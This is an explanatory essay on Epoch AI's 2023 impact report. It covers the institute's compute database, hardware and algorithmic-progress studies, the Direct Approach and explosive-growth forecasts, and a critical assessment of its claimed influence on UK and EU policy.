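# Epoch AI's impact report on its 2023 work

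## What Epoch AI is and what the report contains

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and studies where the technology is heading. It keeps public databases of AI models and the hardware behind them, and it publishes forecasts, essays and economic models. In November 2026, the newest items on its *Publications* page included estimates of chip shipments and of Anthropic's spending on computing. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* is a short annual review that summarizes the year's research, lists people and institutions that used the work, reports on fundraising and hiring, and sets goals for 2024.

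### Epoch when 2023 began

Epoch dates its founding to April 2022. Its seven founding members were Jaime Sevilla (the director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. In *Announcing Epoch*, the June 2022 post that introduced the group, they said they wanted to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on society as large as that of the industrial revolution. They planned to gather, explain and extrapolate data on the previous two decades of machine learning, and to build quantitative forecasting models with tools from economics and statistics. The data would provide parameters for the models, and the models would show which trends were most worth measuring.

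The money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $1,960,000, awarded in June 2022 under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Epoch had no legal entity of its own, so Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving money and handling administration on its behalf. According to Epoch AI (2026), this arrangement lasted until early 2025, when the institute became an independent nonprofit with its own board.

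Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, published at the start of February 2023, gives the starting point for the year under review. Epoch then had 13 people, many of them part-time, or 9 full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time people count as one). The only grant it reported was from Open Philanthropy.

Epoch was close to Open Philanthropy in other ways too. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy advised Epoch, and the founders wanted their forecasts to inform the decisions of grantmakers, among others. Open Philanthropy was therefore a funder, collaborator and intended reader, which matters when reading Epoch's review of its own usefulness.

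### Compute, and why people wanted to measure it

Most of Epoch's work starts from training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each of which sustains 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, for 10<sup>7</sup> seconds (just under four months). The training compute is

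10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

If the company uses 10,000 chips for the same time, it gets 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) more. Companies often don't disclose these numbers, so Epoch's researchers have to estimate them, either by counting the operations a model's design requires or, as in the example, by using the number of chips and how long they run.

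Models also improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. In image recognition, better algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every 9 months, according to a study in Epoch AI's *All articles*, an old list of its blog posts. At that pace, 30 months of progress is equivalent to about ten times the compute (2<sup>30/9</sup>). If the company in the example waited 30 months and then did its 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run with the newer methods, the model would perform roughly as if it had been trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP under the old ones. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure is in effective FLOP, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress since a stated year. It is about 100 times the compute of the original run, with a factor of ten from more chips and another from better algorithms.

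People concerned with AI risk cared about such figures because much of their planning depended on timing. A funder who expects transformative AI in ten years will back different projects from one who expects it in fifty. The speed of the transition matters too. The founders cited an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that speed is highly relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

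Governments have written training compute into their AI rules because it can be estimated, whereas nobody can tell from a model's design how dangerous it will be. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, described the two main thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10<sup>23</sup>. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10<sup>25</sup>. The larger run in the example would be at the European threshold and a tenth of the American one for general-purpose models. Both thresholds count raw FLOP, so as algorithms improve, a model just under the threshold becomes more capable every year. Setting a sensible threshold, or knowing which models it covers, therefore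 requires estimates of both training compute and algorithmic progress, which Epoch tries to measure.

In a comment on *Announcing Epoch* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, a reader worried that analyses like Epoch's could get people excited about building larger models. The reader noted that The Economist had covered Epoch's early work under the title "The blessings of scale". Epoch replied that big companies already had huge incentives to scale up, so talk about scaling was unlikely to make them invest much more, while people working on safety would benefit from seeing the best available estimates. This argument is plausible, but it rests on a judgment about the companies' motives rather than on evidence that the publications had no effect. When another comment in the thread asked how often staff had objected to a planned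 publication, a team member recalled at least three occasions on which Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article because of concerns such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic.

### When and where the report appeared

The 2023 report probably came out in early 2024, but the exact day is hard to establish. The old blog list has no dates, but it runs in order of publication, and the report comes directly after Epoch AI's post *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which cites earlier Epoch work with the year 2024. The wording fits a draft from around the turn of the year, since Epoch refers to its 2024 plans as plans for "next year" and says it is still hiring a designer for a job it advertised in November 2023.

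The report's original title was *Epoch Impact Assessment 2023*. Epoch AI's *Articles*, another version of the blog list, labels it an "announcement" and gives an estimated reading time of ten minutes.

Epoch had posted the previous year's report more widely. Sevilla put *Epoch Impact Report 2022* on the EA Forum on February 2, 2023, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a related forum with many readers in AI safety. The 2023 report doesn't appear to have been posted on the EA Forum. It is missing from the forum's *Epoch AI* tag page, which includes the 2022 report and collects posts about the institute into January 2026. It is also missing from the *Jaime Sevilla* profile, where the entries run to February 2024. Someone else could have posted it without the tag, but if no one did, readers had no obvious public place to question it.

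### The report in its own order

Epoch opens the report by claiming that in 2023 it published almost 20 reports, added hundreds of new models to its database, raised over $7 million and had "a direct impact on government policies". It then gives a short description of the institute, with two testimonials, and summarizes the year and its plans for 2024.

The key findings come next, under four headings. "ML trends" (ML is machine learning) covers the speed and cost of AI chips, the models that fall under the American rules on biological data, and a comparison of the leading companies. "Algorithmic improvements" covers ways to get more out of a model without training a bigger one. "Economics of AI" covers whether AI could speed up economic growth tenfold and how well anyone can predict which jobs it will automate. "Other topics" contains estimates of the physical limits of computer chips and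 of the compute needed for AI that could do most economically useful work. Most of the findings link to the study behind them, which makes this the easiest part of the report to check. The section leaves out the studies of what training runs cost in dollars and of how predictable scores are on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which appear only in the table that follows.

Epoch introduces that table as its 19 research outputs since it wrote the previous impact report. An output here can be a paper, report, viewpoint, dataset, dashboard or interactive model. The table on the web page has 18 rows:

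| Category in the report | Outputs, with their type | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| ML trends | Dollar cost of training runs (report); key trends and figures (dashboard); record improvements in speedrunning and machine learning (paper); *Please Report Your Compute* (viewpoint); compute-based framework for the future of AI (viewpoint); Direct Approach forecast (interactive model); updated database (dataset); AI hardware (report); leading companies in AI research (paper); biological sequence models (report) | 10 |
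| Algorithmic progress | Recycling old models (report); trading training compute for running costs (report); improving models without retraining (paper) | 3 |
| Economics of AI | Explosive growth (paper); predicting automation (report) | 2 |
| Training requirements | The Direct Approach (report) | 1 |
| Scaling laws | Predictability of benchmark performance (report) | 1 |
| Hardware | Energy limits of microprocessors (paper) | 1 |

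The blog list doesn't show what the missing item is. Between the two impact reports, it has 17 of these outputs and one other post, which announces a mentorship program and isn't really research. The eighteenth output, the study of dollar costs, comes just before the 2022 report in the list. Sevilla's colleague Ben Cottier posted it to the EA Forum one day before the 2022 report appeared there, so it can count as new only because Epoch counts from when it wrote that report, not when it published it. Perhaps Epoch miscounted, or the table is missing a row.

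One output more or less matters less than how loosely Epoch counts them. Epoch labels only 8 of the 18 rows as reports. Its phrase "almost 20 reports" also covers five papers, two opinion pieces, a dashboard, a dataset and an interactive model. One of the papers probably took far more work than an opinion piece, but each counts as one output. This matters because Epoch uses the same unit for its 2024 target of 24 to 30 outputs.

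The report also doesn't show how many systems Epoch added to its database in 2023, because it gives no total for the start of the year. Its table puts the expanded database at over 800 systems, while Epoch's October 2023 announcement of the expansion gave a figure of over 500 "notable" systems. The two figures may come from different dates or different rules for inclusion. Both are compatible with hundreds of additions.

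The section after the research covers other activities: grants and donations, new staff, a redesigned website and two mentorship programs. One was a private program for students from MIT and Harvard. The other, which Epoch ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, was a public program for women, non-binary people and trans people of all genders.

The impact section has four parts, covering the media, conferences, mentions by industry and researchers, and policymakers. It mostly lists names, including newspapers, universities, companies and government bodies. The only measure of how much anyone used the work is a reference to "hundreds of citations". On policy, Epoch describes consultations, collaborations and written evidence, which is milder language than in the opening line.

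The last section is "next year's goals and funding needs". The research goals include a model of AI and economic growth and a new database of innovations in machine learning. The organizational goals cover relations with governments, hiring, project management, the website and finding more funders. Despite the heading, Epoch doesn't say how much money it needs. A year earlier, it had asked for $6.07 million over two years and referred readers to a detailed budget.

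### A self-assessment that is also an appeal

Epoch AI wrote its *2024 Impact Report* about its own work, and uses it to invite large donors to get in touch and to welcome gifts of any size. The testimonials also support this fundraising. The report quotes Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, as saying that he had several times suspected errors in Epoch's results, gone through the notebooks, and found that Epoch was right. This praise is unusually informative because it describes someone checking the work. But Epoch chose which readers to quote, and was unlikely to choose one who had checked and found a mistake.

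The report has no section on mistakes. It doesn't list corrected errors, abandoned projects or forecasts that already looked wrong, and it doesn't discuss outside criticism. It also doesn't compare the year's results with the plans Epoch had made a year earlier, or Epoch's spending with the money it raised. (The 2024 report did include spending, but again no account of mistakes.) Annual reports from charities often leave such things out, and the omission isn't evidence that Epoch was hiding anything, but donors can't learn from the report how often Epoch gets things wrong.

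Epoch acknowledges shortcomings only indirectly, through its goals. It wants 1 or 2 additional funders to "solidify the independence and continuity of the organization", which amounts to admitting that it depended heavily on one. It also wants to get better at recruiting senior people and to keep improving project management and review, having already made its review process more thorough and brought in more outside experts in 2023. Finally, it intends to cover models trained with large amounts of compute comprehensively, so its coverage of them presumably still had gaps. Regulators who use compute thresholds would need that part of the database most.

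## The research on hardware, algorithms and economic growth

### The database behind the studies

Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos began collecting figures on AI systems before Epoch existed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla recalled being frustrated that people talked about AI progress without putting numbers on it. Their list grew into the notable models database, which records each model's training compute, dataset size and number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). In 2023, Epoch expanded the database to over 800 systems, added benchmark scores and checked the existing entries.

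A model counts as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognized benchmark, received more than 1,000 citations, had many users, or was historically important. These criteria exclude thousands of minor models, but they also make the trends depend partly on fame, and recent models have had little time to collect citations.

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can estimate the training compute with a standard approximation of about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 1.75×10<sup>11</sup> × 3×10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 3×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the developer only names the chips and the training time, Epoch has to guess how much of the chips' advertised speed the run achieved. For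 AI training this is somewhere between 20% and 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). If a cluster could do 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at full speed during the run, the real figure might be anywhere from 4×10<sup>24</sup> to 1.4×10<sup>25</sup>. The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> falls within that range, so the estimate can't settle whether the law covers the model.

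The database has since grown to over 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a topic page updated in November 2026. That total includes many models that wouldn't qualify as notable, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figure.

Epoch also used its data to check which biological models President Biden's executive order would cover. It found one above the threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which used about six times that amount. The order was unclear about models trained on mixed data, and about general models that developers later train further on biological data. These questions lost their legal importance when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

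Epoch made one of its best-known forecasts by comparing the growth of training datasets with the amount of text people have written. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. They revised this in 2024 to between 2026 and 2032, after other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and other curated sources, and that a model can learn from the same text several times. In the impact report, which came out before the revision, Epoch AI presents the 2022 paper as an example of "cutting-edge" forecasting.

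### Faster chips and slower memory

The hardware study covers 47 chips that researchers used in notable AI experiments between 2010 and 2023, plus 1,948 general graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch took each chip's peak figures from the manufacturer's data sheet and fitted exponential trends. It then repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data to get a 90% range. For the AI chips, the trends were:

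| Measure | Doubling time in years (90% range) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s, 32-bit numbers) | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) | 20 times |
| Calculation per dollar | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | 27 times |
| Speed per watt | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) | 10 times |
| Memory capacity | 4 (3–6) | 5.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 4.1 (3–5) | 5.4 times |

The last column is calculated from the doubling times. Speed grows by 2<sup>10/2.3</sup> ≈ 20 in ten years, and memory capacity by 2<sup>10/4</sup> ≈ 5.7, so after a decade a chip can do about 3.6 times as much arithmetic per byte of memory. Even at the slow end of its uncertainty range, speed grows 14-fold, compared with 10-fold for memory capacity at the fast end of its range.

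Memory matters most in inference, which means running a model after training. To generate one token, a chip has to read the whole model from memory. Nvidia's H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second, so with a 70-gigabyte model (70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each) it can generate at most 47 tokens per second for a single user, though its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000. A faster processor alone would therefore do little for that user. Serving many users at once uses more of the arithmetic capacity, because each read of the model can produce a token for every user.

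The study's main weakness is that its 2.3-year doubling time applies to 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers were already abandoning. Arithmetic with fewer bits is less precise but much faster. On average, 16-bit arithmetic on units specialized for AI was about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip (Epoch's summary rounds this to "roughly 10x"), and on the H100 it was 15 times as fast. An eightfold gain equals about seven years of the ordinary trend, but Epoch had such 16-bit figures for only eight chips. The best-value chip also depends on the number format. An AMD gaming card came first at 32 bits, while at 4 bits Nvidia's RTX 4090 gave about ten times as many operations per dollar. Gains from using fewer bits will eventually end, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

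Epoch warned against judging chips by arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) alone, and three years later it introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a company blog post by Nexithon Technologies, reports some of the results. Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on "agentic" work, meaning long tasks with many steps, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed. Connecting the chips in groups of 72 instead of 8 accounts for a factor of about 1.9.

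Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's agentic inference capacity grew much faster than its raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold. This partly reverses the 2023 picture. If memory had continued to lag, FLOP/s would have overstated progress in running models. The 2023 study was right that memory and communication needed watching, but extending its slow memory trend would have produced too pessimistic a forecast, at least for the workloads in Epoch's index.

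### Getting more from a trained model

Two of the 2023 studies looked at how much a developer can improve a model without a bigger training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. These include teaching a model to use a calculator, asking it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and choosing the best. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, and there's no obvious way to compare a five-point gain on a math test with one on a trivia quiz.

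The paper's solution is to convert each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model with training compute C gets a certain score, and adding a technique raises that score. If a model without the technique would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the higher score, the gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, for instance, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on benchmarks for math and factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that learning to use tools improved performance as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute, while adding about 0.1% to the compute used.

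The comparison probably proves less than a 20-fold gain. The definition assumes that both models used their compute as well as possible, and GPT-3 didn't. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and training data. It implies that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it learned from, and that a better-balanced model could have predicted text as well with about a third of the compute. That would lower the proven gain to about 7-fold.

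Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single number, though they thought the numbers were informative as a group. A technique's gain on one benchmark may also be a poor guide to its gain on another. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained on human examples and preferences, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

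The impact report presents the techniques a little more favorably than the study does. It puts the gain at 10 to 100 times, whereas Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a typical range of 5 to 30. The report also says the techniques add little computation. This is true of the one-time computation, which was never much above 10% of that used for pretraining and often far below 1%, but some techniques greatly increase the computation needed to run the model. One that generated 100 solutions to each math problem and submitted the best multiplied it by 200.

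The other study, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), examines that exchange. It found that developers could get the equivalent of one to two orders of magnitude more training compute by using one to three orders of magnitude more compute for inference. One way to do this is repeated sampling. If a model solves a type of programming problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or over 99%. A developer who can test the programs automatically gets almost all of this benefit, but the extra attempts are of little use without a way to recognize the right answer. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore declined to give a general exchange rate. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later quoted, was that each technique saves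 around one order of magnitude.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the trade-off between training and inference became central to the industry. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score of 70%. This fits the 2023 estimates well, though it covers only one score on one benchmark.

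Reasoning models also seem to have sped up progress overall. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best models have improved by 14 points per year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, so something else may have contributed.

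Davidson and colleagues correctly predicted that enhancements after pretraining would keep improving models. Their finding that such enhancements take little compute applies less well to reasoning models, which developers make with reinforcement learning, where a model practices on problems and earns a reward for good answers. xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on its model Grok 4 as for pretraining.

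### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate how much training compute it would take to build AI that can do most economically useful work. They started from scaling laws, whereas earlier forecasts had often relied on comparisons with the human brain.

A model that writes scientific papers so well that an expert judge can't tell them from human ones could do the work of writing papers. More generally, if a judge needs to read a very long text before recognizing that a machine wrote it, the model can replace a person on tasks of up to roughly that length. The problem is then to estimate how much compute it takes to fool a judge for long enough.

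A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its "loss" measures how badly it does. Some loss is unavoidable, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest is the gap between the model and human writing, and it equals the average amount of evidence that each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote the text. The DeepMind formula from 2022 estimates both parts:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

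N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The unavoidable part is 1.69, and the other two terms are the gap. If a developer splits compute optimally between N and D, ten times more compute divides the gap by about 1.4.

At 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP the gap is about 0.077. A judge who wants odds of ten to one needs ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units of evidence, which takes 2.3/0.077 ≈ 30 tokens. At 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP the same judge would need about 4,200 tokens. People are much less perceptive than a perfect judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the number of tokens by a correction factor.

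The impact report gives the result as 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> effective FLOP, counted from 2024. The range is wide because adding compute closes the gap very slowly. A developer needs about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute to fool the judge for ten times as long, so the full 14 orders of magnitude correspond to only about a 140-fold difference in the length of text. Anyone who accepts the formula but isn't sure whether useful work is more like writing one convincing page or 140 has to be about this uncertain about compute.

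The lower end of the range was within an order of magnitude or so of the largest training runs in prospect, so Epoch was saying that AI able to do most work might not be far away. The upper end, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, is out of reach through better hardware alone. Another of the 2023 studies estimated a roughly even chance that today's type of chip will hit an efficiency ceiling between 6×10<sup>13</sup> and 1.5×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule. Even at the higher efficiency, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would take about 100,000 years of the world's current energy use, so most of the gap could be closed only by better algorithms. The impact report doesn't give a probability for the range or identify its most likely part, so the range doesn't provide a date to plan around.

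As of July 2026, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings was Grok 4's, at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about 18 months into the period. If algorithms had kept doubling the value of compute every nine months, as they did in image recognition, its training run would equal about 2×10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP, already past the lower end of the estimate. Grok 4 couldn't do most economically useful work, but this rules out only the most optimistic edge of the estimate.

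The method has more serious problems than its wide range. Fooling a judge is enough to do a job but often isn't necessary, since a good accountant doesn't have to write like a human, so the estimate is too high. But a lot of work isn't writing, which could make it too low. The upper end also extends the formula some 17 orders of magnitude beyond the largest model that DeepMind trained for its study. It would need nearly 10<sup>22</sup> tokens of text, while Epoch estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 3×10<sup>14</sup>. Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues found in 2024 that DeepMind had also fitted the formula badly. The basic difficulty remains in their corrected version, where fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute.

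### Could AI make the economy grow ten times faster?

Ege Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI* (2023) considers what would happen if AI could substitute for people in most tasks. Rich economies grow by up to about 3% per year, and at 3% output doubles about every 23 years. At ten times that rate, 30%, it would double in under three years.

In standard growth theory, output depends on technology, capital (machines and buildings) and labor. An economy can invest its output in more capital, but it can't buy more people. If capital's contribution is about a third, doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, a 26% increase, and each further doubling takes a larger share of output. AI workers would remove this limit because companies could build them. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Some of the new workers would also do research, which improves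 technology, so output would more than double. That would leave more to invest in the next round, and growth would speed up over time.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that even partial automation could produce a large burst of growth. If AI took over 90% of all tasks and people moved to the other 10%, those remaining tasks would have ten times as many people working on them, and output could rise up to tenfold. If this took nine years, growth would average about 29% per year. After that, the tasks that still need people would limit growth.

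Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections. Regulation is one of the most serious, since governments could restrict AI as they have restricted nuclear power. They reply that the economic and military rewards would be enormous, so restrictions would have to hold in many competing countries for a long time, while the cost of building the technology kept falling. This reply shows that a lasting global ban would be difficult, but it is less convincing about slower obstacles such as licensing, liability and planning rules, which don't need international agreement and could keep growth well below 30%.

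Another objection is that power stations, mines and factories take years to build, however many AI workers there are, and that land and raw materials are limited. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the ultimate physical limits are far above today's output, so the economy could grow explosively for some time before reaching them. Even if those limits are distant, the speed of growth still depends on construction times and on how well AI can find substitutes for scarce inputs. They found explosive growth plausible and thought most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but said that high confidence wasn't justified. The impact report is similarly cautious and lists regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

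The argument is about AI that can replace people in most tasks, so the fact that no rich economy is growing at close to 30% per year in 2026 isn't evidence against it. Epoch used similar reasoning in GATE, the growth model it released in 2025. When growth would speed up depends heavily on how quickly AI automates different jobs. Epoch's other economic study of 2023 reviewed attempts to predict this and found that different methods gave substantially different predictions of which tasks would be automated first.

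## Influence on governments, the press and the AI industry

Epoch AI wants its research to improve decisions about AI. In the report on its first year, it said it hoped the information it gathered would enable better governance. This depends on Epoch publishing data, other people citing it, officials consulting Epoch, and governments then making better decisions than they otherwise would have.

Each link is harder to demonstrate than the one before. An official can put a chart in a document without being influenced by it, and a ministry can consult ten experts and follow none of them. To show that it changed a decision, Epoch would have to name the decision and give some reason to think it would have gone differently without its work. Sorted by these three grades of evidence (cited, consulted, changed a decision), the claims in the 2023 report look like this:

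| Claim | Grade the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The UK science department discusses Epoch's work in a paper on frontier AI | Cited, with signs of consultation |
| Epoch supported the same department through consultations and collaborations | Consulted |
| Epoch supported the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the same way | Consulted, on Epoch's word alone |
| Epoch submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry | Cited |
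| Newspapers and magazines mentioned Epoch's work | Cited |
| Google, NVIDIA and a textbook author mentioned it | Cited |
| Epoch's work received hundreds of citations | Cited |
| Epoch had "a direct impact on government policies" | None, since Epoch names no decision |

### The British paper on frontier AI

The best-documented claim concerns *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2023, just before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. The paper covers what the most advanced general-purpose models could do, how they might improve and what risks they posed.

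Epoch supplied much of the evidence on how models might improve. Three of the figures came from Epoch or its staff: a timeline of eight AI achievements from 2022 and 2023, a graph of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT models, and a graph by David Owen of how benchmark scores rise with training compute. At least ten footnotes also cite Epoch's work on subjects such as training costs and the supply of text. The department used this material to argue that rapid progress would probably continue for several years, but that sustaining the growth of compute and data past 2030 would probably require new approaches.

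It also cited two studies that Epoch hadn't published yet. The department used one, Davidson and colleagues' study of improvements after pretraining, to argue that a wide range of people could cheaply make a model more capable. The other analyzed algorithmic progress in language models. Civil servants probably wouldn't have known about unpublished results unless someone involved had told them, so Epoch's claim to have worked with the department is believable.

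Some of the numbers in the paper are less reliable than the citations suggest. The department wrote that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and credited two Epoch studies. That would require growth of about 5.9 times per year. But according to one of the department's footnotes, spending on compute was tripling each year while the price of compute fell by about 30%. Compute would then grow by 3/0.7 ≈ 4.3 times per year, or about 2 million times in a decade. The larger figure probably comes from comparing a small model from the early 2010s with one of the largest of 2023, which is legitimate but doesn't show the average trend.

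In another footnote, the department calculated that spending on a training run would grow from $50 million to $150 billion in seven years if it kept tripling. Tripling $50 million seven times gives $109 billion. Neither number fits the main text, where the department wrote that developers would have to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds". Epoch isn't to blame for this arithmetic, but it shows that a data provider has little control over how officials use a growth rate.

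The UK government states on the paper's web page that the paper was meant to inform discussions at the summit and doesn't represent government policy. The paper therefore isn't evidence that Epoch influenced policy, however much the department relied on Epoch.

### The House of Lords inquiry

Epoch submitted written evidence to a 2023 inquiry by the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament. The inquiry examined large language models and how the country should respond to them. Written evidence was due by September 5, according to the inquiry page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The committee reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence and heard 41 expert witnesses, but Epoch was not one of the witnesses.

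*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, draws on this submission twice in its chapter on future trends. It repeats Epoch's estimate that the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model could reach between $600 million and $3 billion over the next three years. It also repeats Epoch's forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality public sources, such as books, news and scientific articles, within three years. Epoch revised the second forecast to a later date later that year, so the report still gives the more alarming version.

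The committee also repeated the 55-million figure, but credited it to the science department. The figure then became one of three key figures in a summary for the public, UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024). The summary gives no source for it and describes it as the growth of "computing power" in general, not of the compute used to train AI models. Epoch's work thus reached a wider public than citation counts would show, but in a form that Epoch probably wouldn't have endorsed.

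Epoch's figures were useful to both the department and the committee, but the two drew different conclusions from the same trends about what the government should do. The department saw rapid progress as a reason to do more research on risks, including the risk that people lose control of AI. The committee thought the government had already moved too far towards a narrow focus on AI safety. It wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and called concerns about existential risk exaggerated.

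The committee, which could only make recommendations, published its report in February 2024. Epoch AI claims only that it submitted evidence, which is accurate.

### The European Commission and the claim of direct impact

Epoch says it supported the work of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but it doesn't name a topic, a document or a result. The support may have related to the AI Act's compute threshold, since European negotiators reached a deal on the law in December 2023, but the timing alone is weak evidence and Epoch doesn't claim to have influenced the threshold.

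Epoch AI lists consultations for both the centre and the British department again in 2024, which is modest evidence that the officials found the earlier ones worthwhile.

President Biden's executive order influenced Epoch's 2023 study of biological models, which Epoch wrote after the order came out. The study may have helped people understand the policy, but it can't have shaped the thresholds it analyzed.

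Epoch's 2023 report mentions a "direct impact on government policies" only in its opening line, and nothing later in the report supports the claim. Epoch may have changed a government decision without being able to say so, since it notes on its *Funders* page that it can't always publish its work when it advises governments on sensitive topics. The public evidence supports only a more modest claim, that the British government and the European Commission consulted Epoch.

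### Newspapers, companies and academic papers

Epoch AI names TIME, The Economist, MIT Technology Review and the New York Times among the outlets that mentioned its work in 2023. It doesn't explain how the articles used that work, and a "notable mention" could be a feature built on Epoch's data or a single number cited in passing. The coverage suggests that journalists considered Epoch a credible source. It could also reach officials who don't read technical papers, but Epoch gives no example of this.

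The industry examples are mentions of Epoch's work in Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard and on NVIDIA's blog. These mentions don't mean that either company changed its plans, since both benefit when people expect AI to keep growing, and a product announcement is partly advertising. If Epoch's work does encourage excitement about scaling, as a reader on the EA Forum feared in 2022, it would do so in places like these.

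Epoch also points to François Fleuret's textbook *The Little Book of Deep Learning* and to hundreds of citations in academic and industry publications. These are better evidence that specialists find the work useful, because researchers usually cite a dataset or trend when they need it.

Much of the impact Epoch reports for 2023 came from work it did in 2022. The two papers it singles out as having received significant attention in 2023, on trends in training compute and on whether training text will run out, are both from 2022. Google announced Bard in February 2023, so the announcement almost certainly drew on earlier research too. Of the nine Epoch works in the British paper's footnotes, four date from 2022, four from 2023 and one from 2024. This isn't a criticism of the 2023 studies, since research often takes a year or more to spread.

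### The size of the audience

Epoch gave no audience figures in the 2023 report. They can be worked out from the growth rates it published a year later. Epoch AI reported 229,000 annual active users of its website in 2024, an increase of 265%, so there were about 229,000/3.65 ≈ 63,000 in 2023. The same calculation works for the other measures, and Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) adds another year:

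| Measure | 2023 (calculated) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website users | 63,000 | 229,000 | 987,000 |
| Other sites linking to Epoch's | 340 | 1,700 | 6,700 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 690 | 3,500 | 10,300 |
| Twitter followers | 2,800 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
| LinkedIn followers | 260 | 3,500 | 7,500 |

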